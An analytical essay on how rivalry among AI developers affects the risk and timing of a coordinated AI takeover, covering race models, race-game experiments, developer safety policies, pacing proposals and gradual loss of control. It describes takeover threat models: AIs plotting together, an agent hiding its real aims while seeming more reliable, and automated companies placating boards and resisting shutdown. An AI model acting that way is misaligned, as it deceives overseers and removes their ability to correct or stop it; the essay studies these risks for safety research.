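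People are more likely to act on evidence they can check themselves. Hugging Face had its own logs, and the software maintainer could read the malicious code. An AI that reports a plot before anyone has carried it out may have only a few suspicious messages to show, and the accused developer can say the messages came from a safety test.

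## How rivalry speeds development and hands more work to AIs

Companies that compete may cut safety work to release first, which could bring dangerous AI sooner. If it arrived years sooner, the harm would outweigh the benefit of having rival AIs check one another. The companies' customers also compete, and may hand decisions to AIs because slower firms lose business. This could put AIs in charge of much of the economy even if they never plotted to take over.

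### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk to everyone depends on the winner's safety level.

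The parameter μ measures how much capability counts compared with dropping precautions. If μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would from the largest possible lead in capability. If μ is 10, it gains only a tenth of what that lead would give it.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

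Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s × e ÷ μ = 1/n, which gives

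s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or complete safety if the result is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', it chooses s = x ÷ k, where k = e(n − 1) + 1, again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk. The chance of disaster is

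1 − nμ ÷ ((n + 1)k) if μ is below k, and k^n ÷ ((n + 1)μ^n) otherwise.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, and the chance of disaster is

1 − μ ÷ (e(n + 1)) if μ is below e.

For a larger μ, the formula has an extra term, (μ − e)^(n + 1) ÷ (e(n + 1)μ^n), which is added to the rest. With an enmity of 1, the formulas give these risks:

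| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. At an enmity of 1, five teams become safer than two once μ, the importance of skill, exceeds about 7.3.

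Today's developers are probably closest to the bottom row, because they can see one another's scores on public tests, although those scores leave out unreleased models. In that row, the leader can be cautious only in proportion to its lead. In this model, the narrow margins that make it hard for one provider's AIs to take over alone also push the leader to take risks.

However, the model leaves out much of what matters for a coordinated takeover. The race ends when the first AI is built, so there is no rival AI to check it or conspire with it. The model gives the probability of a disaster but not its timing. It also assumes that safety's only drawback for a team is falling behind in the race, so a lone team would always choose complete safety. A real monopolist would still have to spend time and money on safety.

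### People and models in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They matched 338 people in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and earned 1.4 points more. The game lasted nine rounds on average, but nobody knew when it would end.

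The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The table shows the average score of a player who makes the same choice in every round, against a rival who does the same.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
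|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a 10% risk, a player does better by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At the two higher risks, a player does best by copying the rival. Two players who trust each other can therefore both stay safe, but if one chooses Unsafe, the other has a reason to do the same.

Participants often chose Unsafe even at 90%. Both preregistered predictions failed. People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. An exploratory analysis found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest version of that analysis, for a player who was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

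The paper's title overstates the evidence that falling behind makes people reckless. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show that rivalry makes people less careful than they would be alone. It does suggest that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another.

The effect of adding competitors is no clearer when AI models play. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same race with seven models and up to five players. Larger groups made some models play differently, but not in a consistent direction. Models that could recite the rules often failed to work out what their choices would earn, so their moves may be weak evidence about strategy.

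In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. Competitive dynamics ranked among the five most severe risks, but so did the concentration of power. These ratings are opinions, and the experts thought practical safety measures would reduce the risk from competition to 10% or less.

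### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' own safety policies are the most direct evidence that competition affects how careful they are. Anthropic used to promise to stop training a model if it couldn't show the model would be safe, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

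Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their influence and their ability to do safety research.

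The policy has a stricter rule for when Anthropic is clearly ahead. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. With leads as short as those of 2026, a rival's progress could end the promise within weeks.

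A second rule commits Anthropic to match its competitors' safety measures or delay if all the relevant competitors have strong ones. Competition would then keep standards up. But Anthropic would need strong evidence about its competitors' private work, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often not have enough information.

OpenAI has a similar escape clause. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

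These clauses show that companies want the freedom to respond to rivals, but not that they have used it to cut safety work. Anthropic's policy says that the situation the company fears "has not yet arisen". The 2026 change was also smaller than it looked. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic, the older versions already warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, though they see value in Anthropic being honest about its limits.

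### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

AI progress sped up in 2026. METR looked at how well OpenAI's models predict text they haven't seen before, a basic measure of what they have learned. It calculated that their errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Anthropic's record score on Epoch AI's index in November was also above the earlier trend. Releases came quickly too, with Google bringing out four models in seven weeks that autumn, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

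AIs now do more of the research, which is a likelier cause of the recent speedup than competition. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already competing hard in 2023 and 2024, when progress was slower, and a provider with no rivals could use AIs in the same way. Competition probably has more influence on when companies release a model and how long they test it beforehand.

Competition also helps companies raise money, since investors don't want to miss the winner, and some of that money buys chips that a monopolist might not have bought. But rivals also repeat one another's failed experiments and divide the world's chips among them. If four equal developers merged, they could put four times as much computing power into one training run, and the first dangerous model might arrive sooner. Fernández Domingos and Han mention a finding from economics that competition speeds up innovation in some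 conditions and discourages it in others.

People may also hurry because they think they are in a race, whether or not they are. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that companies with fewer competitors would be less likely to think they are in one. This is plausible, but nobody can compare today's industry with the same industry under one provider, so any estimate of how much rivalry speeds development is a guess.

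### Why rivals struggle to slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and that companies must slow the development of their models' capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, responded favourably.

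Rival AI companies may keep going even if their heads all want to slow down, partly because a company that stops alone delays AI progress only a little. Suppose the leading company stops for a year and the runner-up is four months behind. The runner-up will reach the same level of capability four months after the leading company would have, so the year-long pause delays its arrival by at most four months.

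Rivalry in AI development is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out a version of this model in order to criticise it. Two countries or companies each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

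Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers overstate what the winner would gain and leave out how much racing adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt the winner too. If racing alone were worth 2 instead of 4, a company would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same, but race if it expected its rival to race. People faced the same choice in the race game at the two higher levels of risk.

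Like a plot among AIs, an agreement among companies to slow development is a kind of cartel, and it has the same weaknesses. Each company gains by secretly breaking it, and the others may not notice because developers use their newest models in private. Cartels are also less stable when they have more members. More developers may therefore make it harder for their AIs to conspire, but they also make it harder for the companies to agree on caution.

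Amodei's proposals are meant to make cheating easier to detect and punish. The September essay called for outside evaluators who work inside each company with much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has since started working with some. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require such evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits. The law would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI, and let the government control the pace of frontier AI development.

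Under the proposed speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait hopelessly short, and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, a substantial delay. Both totals are upper limits, since researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

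Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can catch up. It did so while roughly level with OpenAI, which is evidence that close competition does not rule out all restraint. But pausing releases does little to delay the arrival date if a company keeps using its unreleased models for research.

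Competition law is another obstacle to a joint pause. Authorities normally forbid rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a joint pause looks much like such an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of a case can deter companies from working together on safety, even if they would probably win. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the SpaceX business that includes xAI), claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

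Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Felstead suggests Congress could protect specific kinds of cooperation, such as sharing accident reports, or regulators could publish guidance on what they allow. When an American business group consulted antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

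Critics also doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large developers can afford evaluators and audits that might keep newcomers out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A leader does benefit from a slowdown that preserves its lead, which gives rivals a reason to suspect the proposal but doesn't make it wrong.

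Rivalry between countries limits all of these plans. An agreement among American companies would not bind Moonshot or other Chinese developers. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while restricting China's access to advanced chips, but China may see little reason to accept both.

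### Whether competition can make companies careful

Customers will pay for an AI that does what they ask, so developers compete on reliability as well as ability. Amodei thinks they also compete for staff through their safety practices. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

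Investors may not punish caution either. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period, though one morning's trading is very weak evidence.

Customers can only reward the kinds of safety they can see. An agent that hid its real aims but made fewer mistakes than other agents would look like the better product, and customers might even choose it over an honest one that kept stopping to ask for permission.

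A company has a reason to be cautious because an accident it caused would hurt it, but it would bear only part of the cost. Suppose that skipping a test earns a company $10 billion and adds a 1% chance of an accident. If the accident would destroy the company, worth $200 billion, its owners' expected loss is $2 billion, which is less than the $10 billion gain. If the accident would also cost everyone else $5 trillion, the expected loss to the world is $52 billion. Competition makes this worse by increasing what a company gains from being a few weeks earlier.

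A lone provider might also hurry, because it would still want the income and its leaders might want new medicines as soon as possible. If it were careless, there would be no rival to do better. AI Impacts would prefer a single company at each stage of production, with one making the chips, another training the models and so on. Any of them could slow the whole industry, because the others couldn't switch to a competitor. A single company that controlled every stage would also end the race, but everything would depend on its judgement.

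Competition also gives outsiders earlier warning, because companies that need customers tend to release models soon after building them. Researchers can then test the models, and smaller accidents can alert people before a serious one. A monopolist could develop its AIs in private for years. Outsiders get less warning as developers keep their best models for internal use, and Anthropic's pause in releases, however well meant, reduces it further.

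### Losing control without a plot

People could gradually hand control to AIs because they are competing with one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this as a catastrophic risk and credit the idea to Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025). Even if each AI does exactly what its user wants, companies and governments could come to rely on AIs so heavily that people lose any real influence over how society runs.

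The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a version of this in a 2021 story. Companies buy AI managers, and the most automated companies make deals faster than the rest. Their boards let the AI managers act without checking in, because a board that insists on meetings loses business. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction and electricity, until they can run without outside suppliers. The board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just placating them. By the time people are sure the companies aren't serving them, the factories are too well defended to shut down, and the companies are using up the farmland and drinking water that people need.

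AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that the story seemed to assume misaligned AIs without saying so. He argued that a company run by an AI that really served its shareholders would automate just as fast and trade just as much, but would spend the profits on what the shareholders wanted, including food and water. If things were going badly, the AI manager could explain this to the board. Christiano also thought that companies would give up very little efficiency by looking after people.

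Critch answered that the loss might be small in the long run but large during the rush to automate, when a slightly slower company could disappear. He saw the outcome as a failure to bargain, in which every board wishes they would all slow down but none can risk going first. Another participant suggested that AIs that served their owners well might negotiate that bargain for them.

The disagreement depends largely on how much keeping people in charge slows a company's growth. Suppose half of an industry requires a person to approve important decisions and the other half doesn't. If approval makes the first half grow 10% a year more slowly than the second, its share falls from 50% to about 28% in ten years and 13% in twenty. If the difference is 1% a year, it still has 45% after twenty years. These figures are invented, but they show why a small slowdown might be tolerable and a moderate one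 might not.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not a permanent loss of control. People might keep the right to overrule the AIs, the ability to replace them, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They would lose control for good only if these safeguards also disappeared. That would be an AI takeover, but not a coordinated one, and a longer coordination delay would not postpone it.

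It is also unclear how much rivalry between AI providers contributes to this. The pressure in Critch's story comes from competition among the companies that use AI. Shops and banks would compete just as hard if they all rented agents from one developer. Rival developers probably add to the pressure by cutting prices and offering agents that ask for permission less often. A monopolist could charge more and insist on human approval if it wanted to.

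Heavy delegation would make a later plot easier. AIs that already ran the power grid and approved payments would not need to break into those systems, and they might need fewer allies. Officials would hesitate to shut the AIs down in an emergency if staff no longer knew how to do the work themselves. Delegation would bring the arrival date forward, because less capable AIs could take over, and it could also shorten the coordination delay.

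Rivalry offers some protection here if customers spread the work among different developers' AIs, because no one developer's AIs would have all the access. Governments can also require human approval in the most dangerous places. For example, a rule that applied to every bank would remove the advantage a bank could gain by dropping its human checks first. Such rules could be easier to pass before an industry depends on its AIs.

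### The net effect

Competition postpones a coordinated takeover only if it lengthens the coordination delay by more than it brings forward the arrival date. All the figures in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Arrival date comes forward by | Coordination delay grows by | Takeover comes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months sooner |
| 12 months | 12 months | at the same time |
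| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months later |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months later |

The last row shows what might happen under a speed limit, meaning a law that kept companies from rushing but left several of them in business. Rivalry would then bring the arrival date forward by less, and it might still delay a takeover after that date. So there are options besides a single provider and an unrestrained race.

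When the delay is uncertain, competition can postpone takeover on average and still carry a substantial risk of bringing it sooner. Suppose competition brings the arrival date forward 12 months and is equally likely to add 6 or 24 months of delay. Takeover then comes three months later on average, but there is a 50% chance that it comes six months sooner.

Fast progress can also shorten the delay. Suppose rival AIs would need 24 months to organise at today's pace, mostly because they would first have to become better at judging whom to trust. If competition doubled the pace of progress, they might reach that level in 12 months. A single provider's AIs would speed up too, but they would save fewer months because they need less time to organise in the first place. The 24-month gain in the table could then shrink to about 12 months, leaving no overall gain from competition.

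A month before the arrival date may not be worth the same as a month after it. Before that date, researchers can recover from mistakes with misaligned AIs. During the coordination delay, the AIs could already take over if they managed to work together, so people would be relying on catching them in time. Extra months of delay would be very valuable if the AIs were independent enough for a plot to leak quickly. If a shared flaw was likely to keep them all silent, extra months before the arrival date would probably help more.
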